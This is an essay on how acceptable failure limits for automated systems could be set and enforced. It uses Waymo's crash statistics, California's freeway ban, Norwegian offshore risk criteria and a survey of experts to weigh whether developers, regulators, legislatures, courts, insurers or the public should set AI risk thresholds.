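The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. The government published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation. The consultation was due to close on September 9, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The principles were still in draft when MPs debated driverless cars on November 25, according to *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026).

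The draft describes careful and competent driving through ten principles, most of them about behaviour. For example, cars should obey temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and gave several reasons for not adopting one:

- British trials will be too small to show whether a car meets it.
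- Collision records are unreliable in some areas, and risk varies between types of road.
- Collision figures arrive only after the cars are in use, too late for the decision to authorise them.

techUK, a technology trade association, likewise told the government that no single metric would work for every vehicle and setting. RoSPA, a safety charity, warned that comparing overall averages could mask important differences.

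These are good reasons not to require a crash rate before release, but weaker reasons not to set one afterwards. The Act already requires the government to report each year on how well the cars perform. Unless a rate is set in advance, ministers will see the results before they decide what counts as a bad year.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing a rate below that with 95% confidence takes

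3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, so no developer could realistically do this before release.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, mostly by carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance.

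But Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. If this crash counts as a failure, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The Waymo wasn't to blame, so excluding the crash would be reasonable for some purposes, but the human death rate also includes crashes that the surviving drivers didn't cause.

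Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. If its cars really had half the human death rate, they would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to have a three in four chance of showing they were safer.

Injury rates take much less driving to check than death rates. At the rates Waymo reports, a fleet as good as Waymo's would usually need only about 2 million miles to show that it had fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. The UK's worry about small trials therefore applies much more to deaths than to injuries.

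### How Waymo built its comparison

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. It built the benchmark in several steps:

1. It took police crash records and mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counted every vehicle in a crash, not every crash. A typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with crashes per mile would have made them look nearly twice as bad.
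3. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
4. It raised the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

Without the last step, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. National estimates of unreported crashes may not fit these cities, but even a 74% reduction is a large improvement.

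Waymo's cars have no driver to injure and sometimes carry nobody at all, but this probably isn't the main reason they injure fewer people. Crashes in which an airbag opened were also 82% less common, and a Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 Waymo would have expected. This is encouraging about deaths, but the figure also includes serious injuries. A rare fault that was nearly always fatal would barely change the figure until it had killed several people.

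All these figures come from Waymo, which has the most to gain from them. It takes its crash data from its reports to NHTSA, publishes the data for others to check, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, separately analyzed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's more recent figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

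#### The same limit in different cities

The table shows Waymo's injury crashes per million miles in each city. The last column shows what the limit would be if a rule required 80% fewer crashes than local human drivers have.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Allowed under an 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.39 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.34 |
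| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0.65 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 1.29 |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.75 |

Waymo would pass overall but fail in Phoenix and Los Angeles. It would fail in Phoenix even though its cars crash less often there than in San Francisco, because Phoenix's human drivers crash far less often than San Francisco's. A regulator that used a relative limit would have to decide whether people in Phoenix are entitled to safer robotaxis than people in San Francisco.

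The total also combines different versions of the software. If a new release had injury crashes at twice the rate of the old ones, it would have had about 13 after 10 million miles instead of 7, but Waymo's overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. Waymo says the public figures aren't meant to show whether its cars are "safe enough". It says it evaluates each new version against its own acceptance criteria before release, so the developer still makes that judgement first.

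### The freeway ban

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction at least 13 times, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). Six incidents were in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The software either missed the closure signs or prioritized avoiding other hazards. In June, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering the driving systems of up to 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It began updating the software on June 16 (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026).

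On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" due to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets.

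Waymo then issued two recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and one because they mishandled manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls affected all 4,488 of its vehicles, some of which had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes and had no final fix by late November (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

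#### A kind of failure, not an average

The DMV's published reasons concern one kind of failure and don't mention a crash rate. Waymo's 82% figure couldn't have settled the matter, because it covers only injury crashes on surface streets. A car that speeds through a closed freeway lane without hitting anyone doesn't affect it. But both November incidents would count against the cars under the UK's draft principles, which cover roadworks and instructions from officials.

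Even if none of the 11 entries injured anyone, that is too few to show that the risk is low. The chance of an injury per entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The cars also share software, so a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. The three Waymos that entered the same closure probably made the same mistake, whereas three human drivers might have made different ones.

The recurrence probably mattered more than the number of incidents. Waymo had already issued one recall for this problem and changed its software, which should have made further incidents unlikely. When they happened anyway, the DMV had reason to doubt that Waymo understood the fault. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, notes that the DMV acted despite earlier corrective measures.

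The objection to acting on a count of incidents is that it has no denominator. The public data don't show how many closures Waymo's cars handled correctly, or how often human drivers make the same mistake. If passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often on freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody can tell yet, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison. The ban seems reasonable to me mainly because it leaves Waymo free to operate on California's surface streets and will end once Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

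A single limit could hide a similar problem in the health assistant. At one failure in 100,000 conversations, the limit allows 100 failures a day. Suppose an update makes the assistant miss 20 cases of meningitis a day that the old model would have caught, but cuts other failures to 60 a day. The total is 80, so the assistant meets its limit, but few people would want the developer to leave the fault unfixed. An overall limit therefore needs to come with separate limits for the most serious kinds of failure and a rule for kinds that nobody anticipated.

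### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked some respondents about driverless cars and others about human-driven ones, and compared how many found each level of risk acceptable. To be tolerated, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For half of the respondents to find the risk broadly acceptable, it had to be about one-hundredth of the current risk from traffic.

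Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as the human benchmark on injury crashes. That would meet the first standard, if it applied to injuries, but fall far short of the second. Holding Waymo to the second standard would have left the driving to humans, who by Waymo's figures would have been in 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attributed these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this will want a driverless car to drive better than they think they do, so the average driver will seem too low a standard to most people.

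Britain's Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard, and accepted "careful and competent" only when they understood that it meant better than average. One suggestion was that the cars should outperform the top 5% of drivers, but others disagreed. Participants wanted the government to set the standard and said they distrusted safety information that came directly from manufacturers.

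The workshops were not meant to represent the country. The researchers used a chart showing careful and competent driving well above the average, and acknowledge that this may have increased support for that standard. Discussing accident statistics mostly reinforced what people already thought, which suggests that publishing a crash rate won't settle the argument by itself.

Medical staff have also held AI to a stricter standard than people, but by a smaller factor. In 2023, Anders Lenskjold and colleagues reported a survey of staff in a Danish radiology department, taken after an AI system misread a knee X-ray. On average, respondents would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI. The respondents were employees judging a low-risk task, so patients might answer differently about chest pain.

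Anyone who knows the human failure rate can turn such ratios into a limit. In the earlier invented example, nurses on a telephone line failed in 0.8 of every 10,000 conversations. If the public wanted the health assistant to be four to five times as safe as the nurses, the limit would be between 1 failure in 50,000 conversations and 1 in 62,500. The Danish ratio would give a limit of about 1 in 21,000.

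### Fixing a trigger in advance

To enforce a limit after release, someone first has to collect the incidents. For the health assistant, the developer could grade a random sample of conversations, follow up with some users, and pass on reports from doctors. It should count near misses as well as injuries, since a driverless car that enters a closed lane reveals a fault before anyone gets hurt. It should count incidents separately for each version of the model, so that a good record from old versions can't hide problems in a new one.

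The next step is to decide how many failures will trigger a restriction. Suppose an independent evaluator grades 1 million of the assistant's conversations every week, and the rule is to restrict the model after 16 or more failures in a week.

| True failure rate | Average failures per week | Chance of triggering a restriction in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 5 | less than 0.01% |
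| At the limit | 10 | 4.9% |
| Twice the limit | 20 | 84% |
| Three times the limit | 30 | 99.8% |

This rule would catch most bad models within a week or two and would almost never restrict a model that failed half as often as the limit allows. But a model with a failure rate exactly at the limit would have a 93% chance of triggering the rule at least once in a year, so developers would need to keep failure rates well below it. A regulator could also tighten the limit as evidence accumulates, as the FDA did with its two margins for diabetes drugs.

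Rare and serious failures need a much lower trigger. A single incident could require an investigation, and a repeat after the developer claimed to have fixed the problem could require a restriction. Waymo sometimes acts this quickly on its own. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its operations on April 20, the same day that a single empty car encountered an impassable flooded road. It was slower to act on freeway closures. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that an internal safety committee began reviewing the first incidents on April 20, but seven more followed in May. If Waymo had agreed in advance to leave freeways after five incidents, it would have left them in April.

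Where possible, the restriction should cover only the situations where the fault occurs. California closed only the freeways to Waymo, and a regulator could similarly stop the health assistant from advising on fevers in babies without shutting down the rest of it.

Finally, the rules must specify who may impose the restriction. California's new rules for driverless cars do so in one narrow case. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, and the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The DMV used the same power over permits to act on the freeway incidents within six days. Waymo must convince the DMV that its fix works before it can return to California's freeways, but it paused voluntarily in its other markets and, subject to the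 recall, can decide when to resume there.

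## Who should set the limit

Waymo decides when a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and California's DMV can overrule it afterwards. Besides developers and regulators, legislatures, standards bodies, courts, insurers and the public could help set the limit. These groups would probably choose different numbers even if they agreed about the evidence, because each bears a different share of the harm and the benefit.

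### Developers

Developers know the most about their models because they can see how people use them, which safeguards fail and what the fixes would cost. They can also act quickly, whereas a rule that took two years to write might apply to models that nobody uses any more. And they have some reason to be careful, since users may leave a product that hurts people.

But a developer usually pays for only part of the harm. The health assistant's break-even limit was the benefit of a conversation divided by the harm of a failure, $0.02/$2,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the developer pays for a tenth of the harm, a failure costs it $200 and its break-even limit rises to $0.02/$200, or 1 in 10,000, which is the current model's failure rate.

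This assumes that the developer receives the whole benefit. If it receives a share b of the benefit and pays a share h of the harm, its break-even limit is

(b/h) × B/H

A free assistant might earn its developer only a tenth of what it is worth to users. If the developer also bore a tenth of the harm, b and h would be equal and its limit would match society's. If it bore a larger share of the harm, it would be too cautious. The developer of an ordinary product could therefore be either too cautious or not cautious enough. For catastrophic misuse, h is probably tiny, because the victims of an attack aren't customers, may never prove that a model helped the attacker, and could be owed more than the company is worth.

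### Why a company's own limit rarely binds it

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, make the general argument that if a country uses limits on acceptable risk at all, the authorities should set them, because limits written by industry would not in general serve society as a whole. They rely on expected utility theory, which follows Jeffrey's rule of weighting the value of each outcome by its probability.

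As a simple model with invented numbers, suppose that keeping the health assistant's failures to 1 in 100,000 costs $200,000 a day in safety work, and that halving the failure rate doubles this cost. The developer again pays for a tenth of the harm.

| Failure rate | Safety work per day | Harm per day | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,020,000 | $220,000 |
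| 1 in 32,000 | $64,000 | $625,000 | $689,000 | $126,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $220,000 |

Society does best at a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, but the developer does best at about 1 in 32,000. If the developer set its own limit, any limit looser than 1 in 32,000 would change nothing, because the developer would already meet it. Any stricter limit would cost it money, and society's would cost it $93,500 a day. A company that cares only about its own costs will therefore set a limit it already meets.

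Real companies have other motives. Some founders care about safety for its own sake, and a company might publish a strict limit to win customers or head off regulation. The Norwegian oil industry offers some evidence on whether these motives are strong enough.

### The Norwegian offshore industry

Since 1991, Norway has required offshore operators to set their own risk limits. The current rule, *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, comes from Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. It requires operators to set upper limits for the risks of harm to workers, loss of main safety functions, pollution and damage to third parties. Operators that meet their limits must still consider reducing risk further.

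Nearly all the oil companies operating off Norway chose the same limit for the average worker, 10 deaths per 100 million hours on board, according to *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* (Vinnem, 2021). They then left it unchanged for more than 20 years while the actual risk fell almost tenfold. People spent about 55.5 million hours on production platforms in 2020, so the limit would have allowed five or six deaths that year. (Vinnem gives one death every two years, but that matches a limit of 1 per 100 million hours.) The platforms had two fatal accidents between 2001 and 2020. This record understates the risk because decades can pass between disasters that kill many people at once. An estimate that includes such disasters is still only a little over 1 death per 100 million hours.

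Vinnem assumes that companies keep the loose limit because it leaves them free to try unconventional designs. He concludes that the limit has little or no influence on the design or operation of a conventional platform. The regulator's own limits have had more effect. The regulator requires main safety functions to survive accidents and storms with a probability above 1 in 10,000 a year, and for many years these have been the strictest criteria that new platforms had to meet. It also requires free-fall lifeboats and large firewater systems, and operators can't use a risk analysis to avoid installing them.

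The regulator commissioned its own review from the consultancy Proactima. The review, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), found that the limits were mostly trivial to meet and that there were few or no examples of operators tightening them. Analysts spent much of their effort confirming that platforms met limits they obviously met, instead of looking for ways to reduce risk. In a summary, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, the regulator's Ersdal describes weak criteria as "the right choice from a business perspective". Two of the review's authors had written the 2012 paper, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. But Vinnem wrote his report on his own initiative, partly to criticise theirs, and his figures support the same conclusion.

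This fits the prediction that companies write limits they already meet, but it doesn't mean people were harmed as a result. Risk fell almost tenfold under those limits, presumably because of technical requirements, better equipment and experience. The companies' limit also wasn't especially lax by international standards. A worker who spends two weeks offshore and four at home is on board for about 2,900 hours a year, so the limit allows roughly 1 death per 3,400 workers a year, compared with Britain's upper limit of 1 in 1,000.

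The two reviews disagree about what to do. Abrahamsen and colleagues expect authorities to have much the same problem as companies. An authority that can't foresee what an ambitious limit would require will choose a weak one to be safe. They also warn that money spent on meeting a limit may be diverted from other safety work that would have done more good. Vinnem recommends stricter requirements from the regulator and advises against only one option, abandoning limits. He fears that companies would then make more use of "negative ALARP", in which they use cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving out a measure that is already accepted practice.

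He also gives an example in which stricter limits would help the companies themselves. A severe oil spill in the Barents Sea could lead politicians to restrict or even close the whole industry. Each company would bear only part of that loss, and the industry hasn't adopted stricter limits there. AI developers are in a similar position, because one company's accident could bring restrictions on all of them.

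*Risikoakseptkriterier* (Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2023) compared four options for the regulator, and Havtil reports that all had advantages and drawbacks. One of them, based on Vinnem's proposal, would suit AI well. Operators would propose and justify a limit in the development plan, which the authorities must approve before a field goes ahead. They would then tighten the limit over time. A company that expects the authorities to reject a weak limit has a reason to propose a strict one, and the authorities see the company's reasoning.

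### Regulators

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Unlike a company, a regulator has a legal mandate. It can also see the combined risk from all developers, which it would need to know to divide a risk budget among them. If it sets only the limit, developers can find the cheapest way to meet it.

A regulator's incentives are also distorted, often in the opposite direction from a developer's. People blame it for approving a harmful product, but seldom for the deaths that delay causes, known as the "invisible graveyard". Suppose a regulator takes the full blame for each of the health assistant's failures but gets credit for only a tenth of the benefit. Its break-even limit is then 0.002/2,000, or 1 in a million. With the same evidence, the developer would choose 1 in 10,000, a limit a hundred times looser, and society's figure lies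 between them.

The classic evidence of this kind of caution is Sam Peltzman's estimate that the 1962 drug law cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, attributes the caution to the FDA's concern for its reputation, which is hard to repair after the agency approves a dangerous drug. But he also found, in a 2002 study, that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. So regulators do respond to the harm caused by delay when someone draws attention to it. Nobody is likely to do that for the health assistant, because the people a better model would have sent to hospital don't know that it would have done so.

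Too much pressure for speed can compromise safety. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the analysis.

Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within seconds if a flight-control system called MCAS malfunctioned, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and aviation's limit of one in a billion didn't apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the first, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if MCAS wasn't fixed, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The limit was strict, but the FAA had largely let Boeing decide which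 failures it covered, and Boeing misjudged MCAS.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more. Koessler and colleagues warn that checking compliance takes a lot of effort and expertise.

#### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Carpenter examined this with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum testing requirements and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They find four ways in which it fits frontier AI poorly:

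- It is hard to define the product. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a model may behave differently after further training or with new tools.
- Nobody can list all the harms, let alone estimate their probabilities, and a trial has to measure something specific.
- Risks can spread. Most drugs mainly endanger the people who take them, but a model can harm people who have never used it.
- Responsibility is divided. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public.

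Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before relying on approval.

Their objections are strongest for catastrophic misuse and weaker for a narrow use, as IDx-DR showed. A regulator could define delayed urgent care for the health assistant and test each new version for it, though the developer might release updates faster than the regulator could test them.

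### Legislatures

Setting a limit means weighing safety against everything else people want from a technology, and in a democracy elected representatives normally do that. They have occasionally chosen a number. In 1990 Congress put a threshold of 1 in a million into the Clean Air Act for the lifetime cancer risk that a source of toxic air pollution poses to the most exposed person. The EPA treats a risk above that threshold as a reason to review its rules, but generally accepts risks up to about 1 in 10,000, which is about a hundred times higher. A federal court upheld this reading of the law in 2008.

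A number in a law is also hard to update. In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban began to cover risks that hardly anyone worried about. When the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress blocked the ban with a special law but left the general rule in place.

AI changes faster than food additives, so a legislature would do better to decide matters that don't depend on current technology. It could decide who carries the burden of proof, which harms need a numerical limit, and how high a regulator may set that limit. The regulator could then choose a figure at or below that maximum and revise it as evidence comes in.

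### Standards bodies

Standards bodies bring together engineers from many companies and can write more detailed rules than a legislature. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford argued in 2024 that the standards for the EU AI Act can't avoid value judgements, such as what counts as fair, and described three ways of handling them.

A standards body could make the judgements itself, but its committees are technical and tend to exclude the public. Or it could write down the existing consensus, as one major body has mostly done. Where there is no consensus, developers or users would decide. Laux and his colleagues prefer standards that require a minimum level of testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with more legitimacy can make the judgements locally.

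The membership of standards committees is also a concern. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies.

For the health assistant, a standard could specify how to sample conversations, how many graders must read each one and how to calculate the upper confidence bound, without setting the limit itself. A hospital choosing between assistants could use published failure rates to set its own limit. Someone at home with chest pain can't make much use of those rates, so a regulator would still have to set the limit for a public assistant.

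### Courts and insurers

Courts set limits after the harm happens. In a 1947 US case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This test applies cost-benefit analysis to one precaution at a time. It doesn't require anyone to set an acceptable failure probability in advance, and it uses the developer's own knowledge, because the developer has to work out which precautions are worthwhile before anyone sues.

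Liability could also solve the problem with letting developers choose the limit. If the health assistant's developer had to pay for all the harm, a failure would cost it $2,000 instead of $200. In the earlier model, its cheapest failure rate would then be 1 in 100,000, the same as society's, so it would choose the right limit out of self-interest.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability often makes companies pay for less than the harm they cause, because some victims never sue and some defendants can't pay. If only one in ten of the assistant's victims wins compensation, the developer pays for only a tenth of the harm. Courts could in principle correct this by awarding ten times the damages, but they would have to know how many victims never came forward. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would also pay at most a tenth, and multiplying the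 damages wouldn't make it pay more.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed a remedy for risks too large to compensate. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages based on the risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, which even specialists can't do reliably.

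Insurers can base a developer's premiums on its model's failure rate. The health assistant would do about $73 million of harm a year at 1 failure in 100,000, and about $730 million at 1 in 10,000. If every victim claimed in full and premiums matched the claims, the developer would have a reason to spend up to $657 million a year to reach the stricter rate. If only a tenth of the harm led to claims, that figure would drop to about $66 million. Insurance therefore passes on the incentive the courts create but adds little to it. An insurer can also monitor the developer, since its own money is at stake.

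Insurers can't set a limit for a harm they won't cover, so they are least useful for new and enormous risks. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per nuclear reactor, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised government money above the private cover. The nuclear regulator, not the insurance market, went on to set the safety limits. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

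### The people exposed

The people exposed to a risk have the best claim to say whether it is worth taking. Surveys like the FDA's study of weight-loss devices can measure people's preferences, but give them little chance to learn or change their minds. A citizens' assembly gives its members that chance by having them hear evidence and question experts for several days before making recommendations. Organisers choose the members at random to reflect the population.

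Members of an assembly could say how many unnecessary trips to a doctor they would accept to prevent one delay in urgent care, instead of choosing directly between limits of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Analysts would then calculate the limit from that value judgement. If the members said 50, and each trip cost $100, a delay would be as bad as losing $5,000. If each conversation had a benefit worth two cents, the break-even limit would be 0.02/5,000, or 1 in 250,000.

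Critics say that the public doesn't know enough. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that some participants in a 2024 study by GovAI, Oxford and the OECD made this point. It is a good reason not to ask the public about confidence bounds, but a poor reason to exclude people from judging how bad a delayed diagnosis is. A more serious problem is that whoever writes an assembly's briefing can steer its decision. Assembly members also can't be voted out, and an assembly in one country can't represent victims in another.

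In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested public input on AI by asking about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. Participants chose how the model should behave but did not set a limit on how often it could fail.

The OECD came closer with an open consultation on AI thresholds, which ran from July to October 2024. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them also answered the survey of experts. Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". People who fill in such a form mostly follow AI policy already, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public would accept. Participants also had much less to do than members of an assembly,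 since they submitted comments without having to weigh one another's arguments.

### What 166 experts thought

The same study surveyed 166 experts in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives their average ratings of the statements about who should set thresholds for advanced AI. The thresholds included limits on capabilities and computing power as well as risk.

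| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that companies alone should set the limit got the lowest rating in the survey. Respondents disagreed much less with governments alone setting it, rating that about halfway between neutral and "somewhat disagree". They wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and outsiders to be able to verify them (1.56), so they objected less to public authority than to one body choosing alone.

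They worried most about self-interest. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the process scored 1.54, and the concern that companies may downplay risks scored 1.44. But they still wanted to hear from companies (1.12), slightly more than from the people most affected (1.04) and much more than from the general public (0.66).

Respondents gave modest support to making thresholds numerical, or at least ranges of numbers (an average of 0.62), and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. They were exactly neutral on average about barring the release of any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they didn't trust current risk estimates. They gave almost equal support to setting a threshold by cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion or the limits of other industries (0.59 to 0.63). On average, they did not support inferring one from the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02).

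The survey results are suggestive at best. The organisers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and fewer than half took part. Many skipped questions, and about 127 answered the ones on who should set thresholds. Nearly a third of those who gave a location were in the United States. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds were a good idea and may have implied that they were.

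Private-sector respondents were less keen on oversight. For instance, their average rating was 0.5 for the idea that companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. This fits the theory that people's interests shape their views of the rules. But the published averages appear to come from about 12 private-sector respondents and 33 others, which is too few to put much weight on.

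The survey also leaves open how a panel would decide. If every member had a veto, a company could block any limit stricter than its current failure rate. If a majority decided, the result would depend on who chose the members. A panel that advises a regulator avoids both problems, because the regulator makes the decision and can publicly explain any departure from the advice.

### Dividing the choices

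Different bodies can make different choices. A developer is the best source of facts about its model, but a looser limit, a wider margin or a more convenient baseline saves it money, so someone else should have the final say on those. A legislature can settle the burden of proof once, while a regulator may need to restrict a model within days. The table lists who could make each choice, based on the proposals and disputes described so far.

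| Choice | Bodies proposed | Reason | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | Developer proposes and regulator approves, with advice from specialists and users | The developer sees how the model fails, but gains if doubtful cases don't count | Whether regulators know enough to challenge the developer's definition |
| Limit (δ) | Regulator, within a range set by the legislature and with advice from a panel or assembly | Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate, and Abrahamsen and Aven expect industry's own limits to fail society | Experts prefer mixed panels to governments alone, and many are neutral about using numbers |
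| Margin | Regulator, using evidence of what users would accept | A wide margin makes testing cheaper for the developer while users bear the extra failures | The FDA may widen a margin for a drug's other advantages, but the EMA's draft would not do so for advantages that are only expected |
| Baseline | Regulator, with one rule for all developers | Each developer could otherwise pick the comparison that favours it | Developers want to take competitors' models into account, while critics want a fixed baseline |
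| Significance level (α) | Regulator, with standards bodies specifying the method | It trades harm from bad models against harm from delay | Whether to minimise expected harm or to make testing unprofitable for developers with bad models |
| Burden of proof | Legislature | It decides whether a technology that nobody can test properly may be used at all | The MONITOR Act would put it on developers, and Anthropic's draft bill on the government |
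| Verification | Accredited outside evaluators or a government body | Experts rated accredited third parties (1.28) above state bodies (0.89) and companies (0.79) | The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government could do the work faster and more independently |
| Withdrawal | Regulator, with quick review by a court | Harm continues while the parties argue | Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court first, while Mowshowitz wants the model taken down first |
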